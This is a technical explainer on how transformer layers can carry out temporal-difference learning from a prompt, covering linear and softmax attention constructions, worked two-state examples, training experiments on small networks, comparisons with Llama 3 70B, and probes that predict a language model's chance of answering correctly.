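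The estimated value of a state is w·φ, the sum of the state's features φ, each multiplied by the matching number in a list w. The simplest features are *one-hot*, with a 1 for the current state and a 0 for every other state, so w is a list of the states' estimated values.

Standard attention calculates a score for every pair of columns, then uses a softmax to turn the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues used *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax, so a score can be negative and the scores need not add up to anything in particular. With n transitions in the prompt, each layer changes the table Z as follows:

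Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ)

The last factor, ZᵀQZ, contains the scores. The mask M prevents columns from reading the query. The matrix P determines what a column passes on to the columns that read it. It has a 1 in the bottom-right corner and 0 everywhere else, so columns pass on only their bottom entry, and only the bottom row of the table ever changes. The matrix Q determines the scores:

| | Features φ | Features γφ′ | Bottom entry |
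|---|---|---|---|
| **Features φ** | −Cᵀ | Cᵀ | 0 |
| **Features γφ′** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom entry** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C can be any d×d matrix, and each layer can have a different one. If C is α times the identity matrix I, then α acts as a learning rate.

### What one layer calculates

Let y stand for the bottom entry of a column. At the start, y is the reward R in every transition column and 0 in the query. The theorem follows in five steps:

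1. Multiplying out ZᵀQZ gives the score between a source column i and a reading column j. It is (Cφᵢ)·(γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ).
2. Column j adds up the bottom entries of all transition columns, weighted by these scores, so yⱼ ← yⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (Cφᵢ)·(γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ).
3. The factor γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ is the same for every source. The layer therefore adds u·(γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ), where u = (1/n) C Σᵢ yᵢφᵢ is the same list of numbers for every reading column.
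4. Let w be the sum of the lists u from all layers so far, starting from zero. In each transition column, the bottom entry is then yⱼ = Rⱼ + γw·φ′ⱼ − w·φⱼ, which is the TD error δⱼ at the current w.
5. Because the entries y are TD errors, the next layer changes w by w ← w + (1/n) C Σᵢ δᵢφᵢ.

The last line is one update of *batch TD(0)*. "Batch" means it averages over all transitions instead of handling them one at a time, and the zero distinguishes it from the variant TD(λ). In the query column, the reward and the next state's features are 0, so the bottom entry is −w·φ, the negative of the estimated value. The network flips the sign when it produces its output.

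The bottom row holds the effects of the list w, as an error in every transition column and a value in the query column, but w itself doesn't exist anywhere in the network. P and Q are the same for every prompt.

### A two-step example

Suppose the prompt contains two transitions. State A leads to B with a reward of 0, and B leads to the end with a reward of 1. The discount is 0.9, C is the identity matrix, the features are one-hot, and the end has features of 0. The true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. If the query asks about A, the bottom row changes like this:

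| After layer | Entry for A→B | Entry for B→end | Query entry for A | Implied values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prompt) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.225 | 0.225, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.3375 | 0.125 | −0.45 | 0.45, 0.875 |

In the first layer, the A→B column reads the 1 in the B→end column with a score of 0.9. Dividing by n = 2 gives 0.45, which is the correct TD error because B's estimate has just risen to 0.5 and A's is still 0. The query for A reads only the A→B column, which contained 0 at the start, so A's estimate doesn't change until the second layer.

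The first layer can therefore use only immediate rewards. Wang and colleagues point out that because w starts at zero, every next state has an estimated value of zero, so a one-layer network gives the same output even if Q ignores the next state. TD learning thus needs at least two such layers.

Wang and colleagues also ran a 15-layer network built in this way on 300 randomly generated tasks with different states, rewards and policies. The network's weights stayed the same throughout, and its average error fell as the prompt included more transitions.

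### How many layers a distant reward needs

In the example, value moves back by one state per layer. If a chain has H states and the only reward comes at the end, the estimate for the first state stays at 0 until layer H.

After that, the estimate grows at a speed that depends on the *effective rate*, which is α times the share of the prompt's transitions that start in a given state (1 × 1/2 in the example). If all the states in a chain have the same effective rate, the first state's estimate after L layers, divided by its true value, equals the probability of getting at least H heads in L tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability equal to that rate. For two states, three layers and a rate of 1/2, this probability is 0.5. The true value is 0.9, so the estimate is 0.45, as in the table.

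At an effective rate of 0.1, an 80-layer network would move the estimate for the first state of an eight-state chain only a little over halfway to its true value. Irrelevant experience in the prompt lowers the rate further. If the example included 98 more transitions from other states, the rate for B would drop to 1/100, and B's estimate after three layers would be 0.03 instead of 0.875.

A larger C speeds up learning. With C = 2I, the example reaches the exact values after two layers. A specially chosen C can even do it in one, if it is n times the successor representation from the previous section:

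| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 1.8 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 |

This matrix sends B's reward directly to A, but it works only in environments where A leads to B. A network that has to handle unfamiliar environments can't have their transitions built into its weights. Overlapping features also weaken the link between depth and distance, because an error at B changes the estimate for any state that shares features with B.

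A network can also make up for a lack of layers by writing more text. *Chain of thought* is the practice of having a model write intermediate steps before its answer. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), a single linear attention layer performs one batch TD update for each token it generates. Llama chose its moves in the fruit game without writing anything first, so all of its calculation for a move had to fit into 80 layers. This is not a serious limit, because the game needs values to move back by only one step.

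### Why temporal-difference learning is not gradient descent

The construction extends work by von Oswald and colleagues and by Ahn and colleagues on supervised learning from a prompt. According to Wang and colleagues, Ahn's group proved that a transformer's forward pass can carry out *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes a list of numbers, w, in the direction that reduces a loss fastest. In linear regression, each column of the prompt contains an input x and the correct answer. Each layer replaces the answer with the remaining error, the answer minus w·x.

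The TD construction has one additional block, γφ′. For a myopic learner, γ is 0, so this block contains only zeros and the layers perform ordinary regression, using gradient descent on the squared error in predicting the immediate reward.

When γ is above 0, the target of each prediction includes another prediction. TD treats that second prediction as a fixed number and adjusts only the first. Textbooks call this a *semi-gradient* method. The example shows why the result isn't the gradient of any loss. One layer changes the two estimates by

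change in A = ½ (0.9 × estimate for B − estimate for A)

change in B = ½ (1 − estimate for B)

If both changes followed the slope of one smooth loss function, B's estimate would affect the change in A exactly as much as A's estimate affects the change in B. The two effects are 0.45 and 0, so no such function exists. This asymmetry lets value flow backwards from B to A without A's low estimate pulling B down.

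### Three related algorithms

Wang and colleagues showed that small changes to the network let it carry out other algorithms. One is *residual gradient*, which adjusts the predictions for both states in a transition and so is true gradient descent on the average squared TD error. It needs a second row of blocks in Q, containing Cᵀ and −Cᵀ, which changes the direction of each update from φ to φ − γφ′. The network can then reduce an error at A→B by raising A's estimate or lowering B's.

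*TD(λ)* keeps a fading record of recent states, called an *eligibility trace*, and uses each error to update all of them together. Only the mask has to change. Below its diagonal, the new mask contains powers of λ, a number between 0 and 1, so an error also reaches the columns before it. In Wang and colleagues' version, the trace fades by a factor of λ at each step. Using γλ in the mask instead gives the textbook version, which becomes the Monte Carlo method when λ is 1. In a prompt with several episodes, the mask would also have to cut the trace at the end of each one.

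The table compares the estimates for A and B in the two-step example, with C = I and a trace that fades by 0.9.

| After layer | TD(0) | Residual gradient | TD(λ) with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225, 0.75 | 0.225, 0.55 | 0.675, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.875 | 0.36, 0.65 | 0.79, 0.875 |

Residual gradient is slower because A's low estimate keeps B's estimate from rising as quickly. With TD(λ), the reward affects A in the first layer, so the rule of one state per layer applies to TD(0) but not to all TD methods.

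*Average-reward TD* has no discount and measures each reward against the average of the rewards so far. Its error is δ = R − average + w·φ′ − w·φ. Computing this error requires two attention heads and an extra row in the table, which starts at zero and serves as memory. One head computes the rewards minus their running average, and the other the difference between the two states' values. The layer adds both results to the memory row and leaves the rewards unchanged.

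### Softmax attention

Language models such as Llama use softmax attention, which Wang and colleagues' theorem does not cover. In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for softmax attention. Each column of their prompt contains a state's features, the reward and two memory entries. One entry stores the current estimate for the state, and the other stores the discounted estimate for the next state.

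An attention head adds the reward to the next state's estimate and subtracts the current state's estimate, which gives the TD error. For each state, the head then sums the errors from all the transitions, using softmax weights. The more similar a transition's starting state is to the state being updated, the larger its weight. A second head makes the same calculation, multiplies the result by γ and moves it one column to the left, where it updates the estimate for the next state. The construction is closer to a real transformer but not identical to one, because ordinary attention has no built-in shift.

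One advantage of softmax over linear attention is that irrelevant experience hardly slows learning if the similarity scores are sharp enough. A state's own transitions then receive nearly all of its attention weight, even if they are only a small part of the prompt. The disadvantage is that softmax weights are never exactly 0, so every error slightly affects the estimates for all other states.

To guarantee that the estimates converge, Xie and colleagues assume that this leak is small. In the long run, the share of each state's attention that goes to its own transitions must exceed (1 + γ)/2, which is 0.95 when γ = 0.9. In the two-state example, this share is only 0.73 with unscaled one-hot features, but tripling the scores raises it to 0.953.

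Under this assumption, part of the error shrinks by a constant factor with each layer, and the rest depends on how much experience the prompt contains. With γ = 0.9, the guaranteed reduction is at best about 5 per cent per layer, which would leave just under 2 per cent of the original error after 80 layers. With γ = 0.99, it is at best 0.5 per cent per layer, which would leave about 67 per cent. These figures describe the worst case, and actual convergence can be much faster. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves that the expected TD error shrinks exponentially with depth for linear attention.

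### From evaluating a policy to improving it

Demircan and colleagues compared Llama with Q-learning, which uses the value of the best next action. Neither theorem covers Q-learning, because both networks evaluate a fixed policy. Two papers from 2026 extend the constructions to methods that improve a policy.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) uses a single layer of linear attention. The prompt includes the current list w, and the layer outputs the updated list instead of a value. An agent acts using the new w, adds its experience to a new prompt, and runs the network again. One set of weights implements *SARSA*, which is like Q-learning except that it uses the value of the next action the agent actually took. Another implements *actor-critic*, which has one list of numbers for values and another for action preferences,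 and updates both with the same TD errors.

Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, did the same for Q-learning, using two layers per update. For each transition, the prompt lists the features of every action available in the next state. The first layer compares these actions using softmax attention, and the second performs the update using linear attention. Softmax returns a weighted average instead of the true maximum, and the *temperature* setting determines how close the two are. If two actions have values of 5 and 4.8, a temperature of 0.2 gives the better one 73 per cent of the weight, so the next state's value is estimated as 4.95 instead of 5. Mo and colleagues proved that the difference from true Q-learning shrinks exponentially as the temperature approaches 0.

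In both papers, the prompt supplies w. The fruit game's prompt contains only moves, fruit and points, so Llama would have to compute all its estimates in its activations. The theorem by Mo and colleagues also assumes a mask that restricts each transition to its own list of next actions, and a language model would have to learn this restriction.

The earlier *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) takes a different approach, showing that a transformer can implement a version of UCB-VI, a planning algorithm. The algorithm counts transitions, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and calculates values backwards from the last step of an episode. For episodes of H steps, the network needs 2H + 8 layers, or 12 for the fruit game. Its width grows in proportion to HS²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. On a grid of 25 squares with four moves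 and ten-step episodes, HS²A is 25,000, about three times the 8,192 numbers in Llama's residual stream. The true width is this figure times an unstated constant.

Wang and colleagues call this network overly complicated and say there is no evidence that training could produce it. It is still a useful comparison because its depth also grows with the number of steps. If a language model needed more layers to value states further from a reward, it might be using either TD learning or planning.

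### Where the error would appear in a language model

The constructions all calculate TD errors, but in different parts of the network.

| Construction | Method | Where the TD error appears |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TD(0) | In the residual stream, at every past transition |
| Xie and colleagues | TD with softmax weights | In what an attention head passes on from each past transition |
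| Liang and Lai | SARSA and actor-critic | In the attention score between the query and each past transition |
| Mo and colleagues | Q-learning | In the same kind of attention score, in the second layer |

An SAE trained on the residual stream would be most likely to find the error in the first case. In the second, the residual stream contains the reward and the two estimates separately. A linear probe could combine them into a TD error, but the SAE might not have a single latent for it. In the last two cases, the error is a connection between two positions, so researchers would have to examine attention scores to find it. An ordinary softmax head could not represent a negative error as a single score, because its attention weights are always positive.

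Wang and colleagues' construction leads to the most specific prediction. At each past transition's position, one direction in the residual stream should contain the raw reward in the earliest layers, and in later layers the TD error after one update, then two, and so on. In a predictable environment, the errors should shrink towards zero with depth. If rewards are random, individual errors remain, but errors for the same state should average close to zero. At the query position, the network should contain a value but no error.

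The latents that Demircan and colleagues found do not closely match the construction. They compared the latents in every layer with the same averaged errors from a Q-learning model. Those averages mix transitions from different states, while the construction adds up errors separately for each state when the features are one-hot. They did find both value latents and TD latents at the token before each move, which is compatible with the construction because that token has to serve as a query for the current choice and as a record of the last transition for later choices. But the comparison could not show whether the error at a given transition changes from one update to the next across layers.

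Lesions would have different effects in the first two constructions. Wang and colleagues' network overwrites the rewards with errors, so setting all the errors to zero halfway through the network would stop learning and leave the query at its current value. Xie and colleagues' network keeps the rewards, so later layers could start again from them. In the task with the hidden graph, the correlation with the TD error recovered a few layers after the lesion. This fits the second design better, though the recovery could have other explanations.

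### What changes when tokens can read only earlier text

Llama could not run Wang and colleagues' network unchanged, because Llama's attention is *causal*, meaning that each token can read only itself and earlier tokens. In the two-step example, the column for A→B reads the column for B→end, which comes later. Adding text to a prompt never changes the activations at the tokens before it, so later experience cannot correct the errors stored there.

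With causal attention, the estimate for A in the example stays at 0 however many layers the network has, because the A→B column cannot attend to the later B→end column, which contains the reward. If the prompt contains the same episode twice, the second A→B column can attend to the first B→end column. The estimate for A is then 0.14 after three layers, compared with 0.45 without the causal restriction, and it approaches 0.9 with more layers.

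A causal version would therefore need repeated episodes to move value backwards, as an ordinary TD learner does, and the error at each transition would depend only on earlier experience. In this respect it is closer than the original construction to the Q-learning model that Demircan and colleagues used.

This suggests a simple experiment with a single episode in which A leads to B and B leads to a reward. After that episode, a planner or a Monte Carlo learner can immediately assign A a high value, but a causal network that stores errors only at past transitions can't until it has seen A again. Longer chains would test the effect of depth. If value moves back one state per layer, a probe should find the value of a state next to the reward in earlier layers than that of a state 20 steps away. In the fruit game, the difference would be a single layer, which is probably too small to detect.

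A model that values A after one episode could still be using TD learning if it first collects the transitions at a later token. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar network, which compresses the transitions into a smaller set of columns within the forward pass and then runs TD on those columns. A language model that worked this way might have no TD errors at the tokens of past transitions, so failing to find them there would be evidence against Wang and colleagues' construction but not against in-context TD in general.

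Compression also makes TD harder to distinguish from planning. If the features are one-hot and the network merges all visits to a state into one column of averages, the columns contain the same information as a planner's transition table. As with the successor representation, repeated TD updates then differ from planning with that table only in the learning rate.

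## Which training leads a transformer to temporal-difference learning

A proof that certain weights make a transformer carry out TD updates does not show that training ever produces those weights. The answer depends on what the training asks of the network, and three kinds of training matter here:

- **Training on values.** The network reads a record of experience and outputs the value of a state.
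- **Training on imitation.** The network predicts the actions of another agent, which may still be learning or may already know the best action.
- **Training on text.** The network predicts the next token, as Llama 3 70B did.

Researchers have observed in-context TD learning in very small networks trained on values. Some of the evidence from imitation training suggests that transformers learn other methods. No comparable experiment exists for a large model trained on text.

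### Training a small network on values

Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer whose layers share two matrices, P and Q. Each state had four features, so each matrix was 9×9 and the network had 162 weights. The TD construction needs only nine nonzero weights, one in P and eight in Q. All 162 weights started as small random numbers, and training could change any of them.

The tasks were ten-state variants of *Boyan's chain*, a standard test problem. From most states the chain moves forward by one or two places, and from the last state it jumps to a random one. The researchers drew new transition probabilities, rewards and features for each task. The network received 30 transitions and a query state, and its output was its estimate of that state's value.

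The researchers trained the network with TD errors. If v(s) is the network's output for state s and θ stands for its weights, a move from s to s′ with reward r changes the weights by

θ ← θ + α (r + γv(s′) − v(s)) ∇v(s)

Here ∇v(s) is the direction of weight change that raises v(s) fastest. The rule pushes the network towards accurate values but does not specify how the layers should calculate them.

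Training covered 4,000 tasks with 320 updates each, 1.28 million in total, and took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. Across 30 runs with different starting weights, the trained matrices closely matched the TD construction, apart from a scaling factor that only changes the learning rate. The average absolute value of the other weights stayed near zero, so the match did not come from positive and negative weights cancelling out between runs.

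Networks with two and four shared layers learned the same pattern. A one-layer network learned the simpler version that ignores the next state, which is equivalent at that depth. When each of three layers had its own weights, the first layer matched the construction, but the block of Q that multiplies the next state's features was weaker in the deeper layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the layers take on slightly different roles. The last layer has a simpler explanation. The block has no effect there because only the query's entry counts as output, and the query column has zeros in place of the next state's features.

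The same architecture can also carry out residual gradient, but training consistently led to TD. This makes sense for a three-layer network, because residual gradient needs more layers to reach accurate values. Training could not have found TD(λ) in its constructed form, because that algorithm requires a different mask and the mask was fixed, so TD was compared with only a limited set of alternatives.

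The tasks also had to vary in both their transitions and their features for in-context TD to emerge. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tasks must be difficult enough. Variation probably matters because training can build anything that stays constant across tasks into the weights, so the network no longer has to work it out from the prompt. The matrix that solved the two-step example in a single layer is an extreme case of this.

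The researchers report that in-context TD also emerges in a three-layer softmax transformer and in tasks based on CartPole, a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They could not check the softmax network's weights against a construction for linear attention, so they compared its value estimates, and their sensitivity to the query's features, with those of a TD learner whose learning rate they had tuned. This is weaker evidence than matching weights, because different algorithms can produce similar values.

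### Why training might settle on these weights

Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem, Theorem 2, that gives a partial explanation. It covers a one-layer network and the average update over all tasks. It assumes that the features are independent of the transitions and rewards, and that their distribution stays the same when two features are swapped or the sign of one is flipped.

Under these conditions, a small set of weights forms an *invariant set*, which training cannot leave once it has entered. Only three numbers vary within the set. One is the corner entry of P. The other two determine how much a past reward counts when the query resembles the state before the reward, and how much it counts when the query resembles the state after it.

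The proof relies on symmetry. For example, one weight connects feature 1 of a past state with feature 2 of the query. For every task, an equally likely task has the opposite sign for feature 1. Inside the set, the network gives the same output for both tasks, but their updates to this weight have opposite signs and cancel. Swapping features similarly shows that the weights connecting each feature to itself must all change by the same amount.

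Training that starts in an invariant set stays there, but training that starts outside it, even nearby, may move away. The set also includes networks that do not perform TD, such as one that always outputs 0. Because a single layer can use only immediate rewards, the theorem does not cover the step that distinguishes TD from a myopic learner.

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, extends the analysis to many layers with shared weights. The prompt now lists every state once, with its reward and the average features of the states that can follow it. The loss is the size of the average training update. The paper proves that, with the TD weights, this loss approaches zero as the number of layers goes to infinity.

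The proof multiplies the expected TD error, which shrinks at least as fast as γᴸ, by the network's sensitivity to its weights, which grows no faster than roughly L². For γ = 0.9, the main term of this bound, γᴸ(L² + L)/2, is about 20 with 30 layers and 0.13 with 100, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The bound is therefore useful only for deep networks, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

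The follow-up correctly describes the TD weights as a global minimiser of the loss, since the loss cannot be negative. But this loss is zero wherever the average update is zero, so any resting point of training is also a global minimiser. The theorem shows that training would tend to leave TD weights unchanged in a very deep network, but not that training reaches them from a random start or that there are no other resting points.

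The follow-up experiments are more informative about that question. The researchers trained 30-layer networks on 20,000 tasks, in 20 runs. One version used TD errors and the other used Monte Carlo returns, which add up the actual rewards over 200 steps. Apart from mild noise, both versions ended with the TD weights. Monte Carlo training involves no TD errors, so TD in those networks cannot have come from the training algorithm. Training a language model without TD errors therefore does not in principle prevent it from learning TD updates.

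This training did not require TD rather than planning, because the prompts contained the exact average of what follows each state, which a learner would normally have to estimate. With a learning rate of 1, TD updates on such averages are identical to planning, as they were for the successor representation. However, the trained networks also worked on prompts with ordinary sampled transitions, where the same weights perform TD, and their errors fell as the prompts got longer.

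*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* studies a more realistic setting, in which the network estimates values from a single sampled sequence of states and rewards. The paper proves that the error falls by a constant factor with each generated token until it reaches a floor, which depends on how much experience the prompt contains. It also proves that the TD weights again globally minimise a training loss.

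### Earlier networks trained by reward or imitation

Research on learning with fixed weights began before transformers. In 2016, Duan and colleagues and a separate group led by Jane Wang trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning on many related tasks. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a memory forward. After training, these networks could adapt to a new task by changing only that memory. In 2018, Wang and colleagues used the approach to model how brain areas divide up learning, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex.

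Jane Wang's group trained its 2016 networks with A3C, an actor-critic method that uses value errors. This does not show that the networks also computed such errors in their own activations.

*Algorithm distillation*, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model by imitation instead of reward. As *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes it, researchers first run ordinary reinforcement learning programs and record everything they do, from poor early episodes to good late ones. They then train a sequence model to predict each action from all the experience before it. In one test on bandits whose best options were the opposite of those in training, the model's choices still improved as its history grew.

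Wang and colleagues find it unsurprising that a network trained to copy a learning algorithm behaves like one. Lin and colleagues proved that such a network reproduces the behaviour of the algorithm it was trained to copy. But their proof covers only the network's actions, and a network can match a Q-learner's actions without calculating them in the same way.

Llama's task on the 5×5 grid has the same form, although nobody had trained it specifically to predict a Q-learning agent's moves. If Llama's latents do carry TD errors there, those errors may be part of its model of the agent it is observing, rather than a way for Llama to learn to collect rewards itself.

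In 2023, Lee and colleagues introduced the *decision-pretrained transformer*, which reads a record of exploration in an unfamiliar environment and learns to predict the best action in a given state, rather than a learner's next action. The training data doesn't demonstrate gradual learning, so the network can use any method that works.

### A network that learned something else

In *From Memories to Maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan used Lee's method to find out which algorithm such a network learns. They trained three-layer transformers with ordinary causal softmax attention on 5×5 grids with a hidden goal and on tree-shaped mazes with up to 127 states and a reward at the end of one branch. Each state appeared as a list of ten random numbers, and new environments used new numbers, so the network could not recognise a state from training.

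The network learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning. In the grid, it performed almost as well as possible after encountering the reward once. Q-learning programs did worse, even when trained repeatedly on the same experience until their errors stopped changing. In tests of whether the network would take shortcuts through squares it had never visited, it did so more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent by chance.

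Fang and Rajan then looked for values in the activations. They defined the value of a state as γᵈ, where d is the number of moves to the goal. In the grid, a linear probe recovered this value accurately, but it was more accurate when d was the straight-line distance. The agent cannot move diagonally, so a goal three squares across and three squares up is 6 moves away but only 4.2 squares in a straight line. With γ = 0.8, the true value is 0.26, while the straight-line version is 0.39. The network apparently represented where things are, and the probe could derive something like value from that.

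This is a working example of the distance explanation for Llama's latents in the grid task.

In the tree mazes, the probe explained at most 53 per cent of the variance in value (γ = 0.8), and it was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward. Such a signal could not guide the network through a seven-level maze.

The network also showed no sign of conventional planning. A planner that works out a route when it has to act needs information about the states along the way, but blocking the network's attention to those states did not disrupt its choices. The experiences that mattered most involved the current state or the goal.

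Instead, the network seems to have learned a separate method for each environment:

- **Grid.** The first layers work out the coordinates of each square. The second layer compares the current position with the goal, and the network moves in that direction.
- **Tree maze.** In a full maze, the best move is back towards the root in all but 6 of the 127 states. The network marks the remembered transitions that lie on the path between the root and the reward. It then checks whether the current state is on that path and otherwise heads for the root.

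The maze method is more like planning than the attention tests suggest. According to Fang and Rajan, the network marks the path while processing its memories, before it has to choose, by linking transitions backwards from the reward. Value spreads the same way in planning and TD. The tests rule out tracing the route at the moment of choice, but not a similar calculation earlier.

The network's performance in the grid also bears on the causal version of Wang and colleagues' construction. The network did equally well from squares it had visited only before finding any reward. A causal network that relied only on TD errors stored at past transitions would have no useful values for those squares, because the reward came later.

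This network may have failed to learn TD for at least two reasons. Its target was the best action, so it never had to produce a value. The grid also had the same layout in every task, and Wang and colleagues found that in-context TD does not emerge when transitions stay fixed. The mazes did vary in shape during training, but in all of them going back to the root was usually right. Training the same network on values in one condition and best actions in another, with varied layouts in both, would separate these explanations.

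### The distance from small networks to language models

A similar debate took place over the claim that language models learn from examples in a prompt by gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish two hypotheses that earlier work had tended to merge: that some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent on a given task, and that the weights of models trained on natural text do simulate it. They argue that the evidence supported only the first, because researchers had either chosen the weights by hand or trained the networks on the same narrow kind of task they later used for testing.

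The same objection applies to TD. Wang and colleagues' network received only transitions followed by a query, and its only task was to predict values. The table compares it with the other networks.

| | Wang and colleagues | Fang and Rajan | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One column per transition | One token per transition | Words, with each transition spread over many tokens |
| Attention | Linear, with access to later columns | Softmax, earlier tokens only | Softmax, earlier tokens only |
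| Training tasks | Random chains | Grids or tree mazes | Text on many subjects |
| Training target | Value of a state | Best action | Next token |
| Layers | 3, with shared weights | 3 | 80, with separate weights |

The input format affects how much a transformer has to compute to use TD. In the fruit game, Llama has to find the state, action, next state and points in different places in the text and work out which belong together, whereas Wang and colleagues' prompt puts them in one column. Their prompt also supplies the next state's features already multiplied by γ, so the network doesn't have to determine how much future rewards should count. The fruit game's prompt doesn't specify a discount, so a language model that used TD would have to get one from somewhere else.

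Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of a real model. In one gradient-descent construction, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some matrices would be zero at the size of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices contain far fewer values near zero. The TD construction is about as sparse as the gradient-descent one. With 4,096 features and C proportional to the identity matrix, only about 0.012 per cent of the entries in Q would be nonzero.

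But this comparison is not decisive for either algorithm. The same calculation can use any set of directions in the residual stream, and rotating those directions turns a matrix of mostly zeros into one with almost none. A real model might also use only a few of its many attention heads for the task. A better test would look for properties that rotation doesn't change. In the TD construction, for example, P passes on information along a single direction, whichever direction that is.

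Shen and colleagues' argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. They confirmed this by giving LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten orders. Its output probabilities varied more than those of copies trained on the examples with gradient descent, including variants of the method that depend on order.

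Wang and colleagues' TD(0) network adds up the errors from all transitions, so shuffling the columns of its prompt doesn't change its output. But Kwon and colleagues' language models were much more likely to exactly repeat their best earlier attempt when it came last in the prompt. A model that behaves this way is not running batch TD on the whole prompt.

TD that updates after each step depends on the order of episodes. Suppose an estimate starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the same final move earns 9 points once and 0 points once. If the 9 comes first, the estimate ends at 0.81, and if it comes last, the estimate ends at 0.9. A batch update that averages the two errors gives 0.45 either way. Reordering whole episodes in the fruit game would therefore test whether Llama is sensitive to order and how large the effect is. If Llama uses this kind of TD, the size of the effect should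 match the learning rate that best explains its choices. A much larger effect would suggest that Llama simply favours recent text.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples they had used as prompts. On the news task, the fine-tuned model reached 42 per cent accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 per cent. With few examples, prompting generally worked better than fine-tuning, and the two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently. These results count against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence about the constructions, in which gradient descent changes a small set of numbers held in the activations. The researchers tried to approximate this by fine-tuning one part of a single layer, but acknowledge that they could not search all the possible parts. They conclude that the equivalence remains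 an open hypothesis.

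## Estimates of the model's own chance of success

Xu and colleagues define the value of a partial answer as the model's chance of finishing it correctly. Suppose this chance is 0.6, and the next paragraph is equally likely to raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3. The TD error will be +0.3 or −0.3, which averages to zero. An accurate estimate can therefore jump when the model finds the key step or makes a mistake, but the direction of the jump can't be predicted from the text so far.

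In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model an additional output, called a value head, to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. In 2025, Cencerrado and colleagues used a linear probe to predict whether a coming answer would be correct from only the activations for the question. Du and colleagues studied a model that reasons in its activations instead of in written text, and they could distinguish the intermediate steps that led to correct answers from those that led to wrong ones. Such methods typically use the full activation vector. Xu and colleagues asked whether a few of its coordinates hold the same information.

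### How the value probe works

The procedure for one layer has five steps:

1. The language model answers each problem, and a program marks the final answer as right or wrong.
2. The researchers record the residual stream at every token of the answer.
3. A two-layer probe with 1,024 hidden units turns each vector into a single number, V.
4. Training makes the probe's squared TD errors as small as possible. Between successive tokens, the error is γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁). At the end, it is r − V(s), where r is the mark and s is the complete answer.
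5. For each coordinate of the residual stream, the researchers add up the absolute weights that connect it to the hidden units. They then disconnect the coordinates with the smallest totals.

The discount γ is 0.99999, so a reward 1,000 tokens away loses only 1 per cent of its value.

Disconnecting about 99 per cent of the coordinates hardly changed the probe's ability to predict success. Xu and colleagues named the remaining coordinates *value neurons*. Qwen-2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates, so 1 per cent is about 36. The researchers found value neurons for mathematics, science questions, programming and instruction-following, in models from several families.

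The result does not necessarily mean that the information is sparse, because if many coordinates carry the same information, almost any small group of them would be enough. Training a probe on 36 random coordinates would help test this. Xu and colleagues point out that a single number could in principle hold enough information to predict a yes-or-no outcome, so it isn't surprising that a few coordinates are enough.

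### How well the probe predicts success

The researchers mainly tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. They measured its *AUC*, the probability that the probe scores a question the model goes on to answer correctly higher than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The value neurons reached an average AUC of 0.67, while question length alone reached 0.62. Most of the probe's predictive power at this point may therefore come from simple properties of the question. The results were similar when the researchers trained a probe on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

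| Predictor | AUC on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.692 |
| Question length | 0.661 |
| Linear probe on all coordinates | 0.641 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.640 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.570 |

Differences of this size are hard to establish on one set of problems. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the researchers used 80 per cent of the problems for training, which leaves 100 MATH500 problems for testing. If the model gets 75 of those right, an AUC of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.06. The averages over several models and sets of problems are more reliable.

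The probe also has about 3.7 million weights when it reads Qwen-2.5-7B, and it is trained on only 400 MATH500 problems, each of which provides many tokens but only one mark. Overfitting would explain why some pruning improved the predictions in one of the February experiments.

That experiment compared the probe's scores with Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo's success rate over 32 attempts at each problem. The rank correlation was 0.47 for the value neurons and 0.46 for a linear probe on all coordinates. The model's stated confidence barely correlated with its success rate (0.08).

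On another set of mathematics problems, the AUC at the end of the answer was mostly above 0.8. By then the activations can reflect the whole solution, including any contradictions or signs that the model got stuck. Answer length would be an informative baseline here, as question length was earlier.

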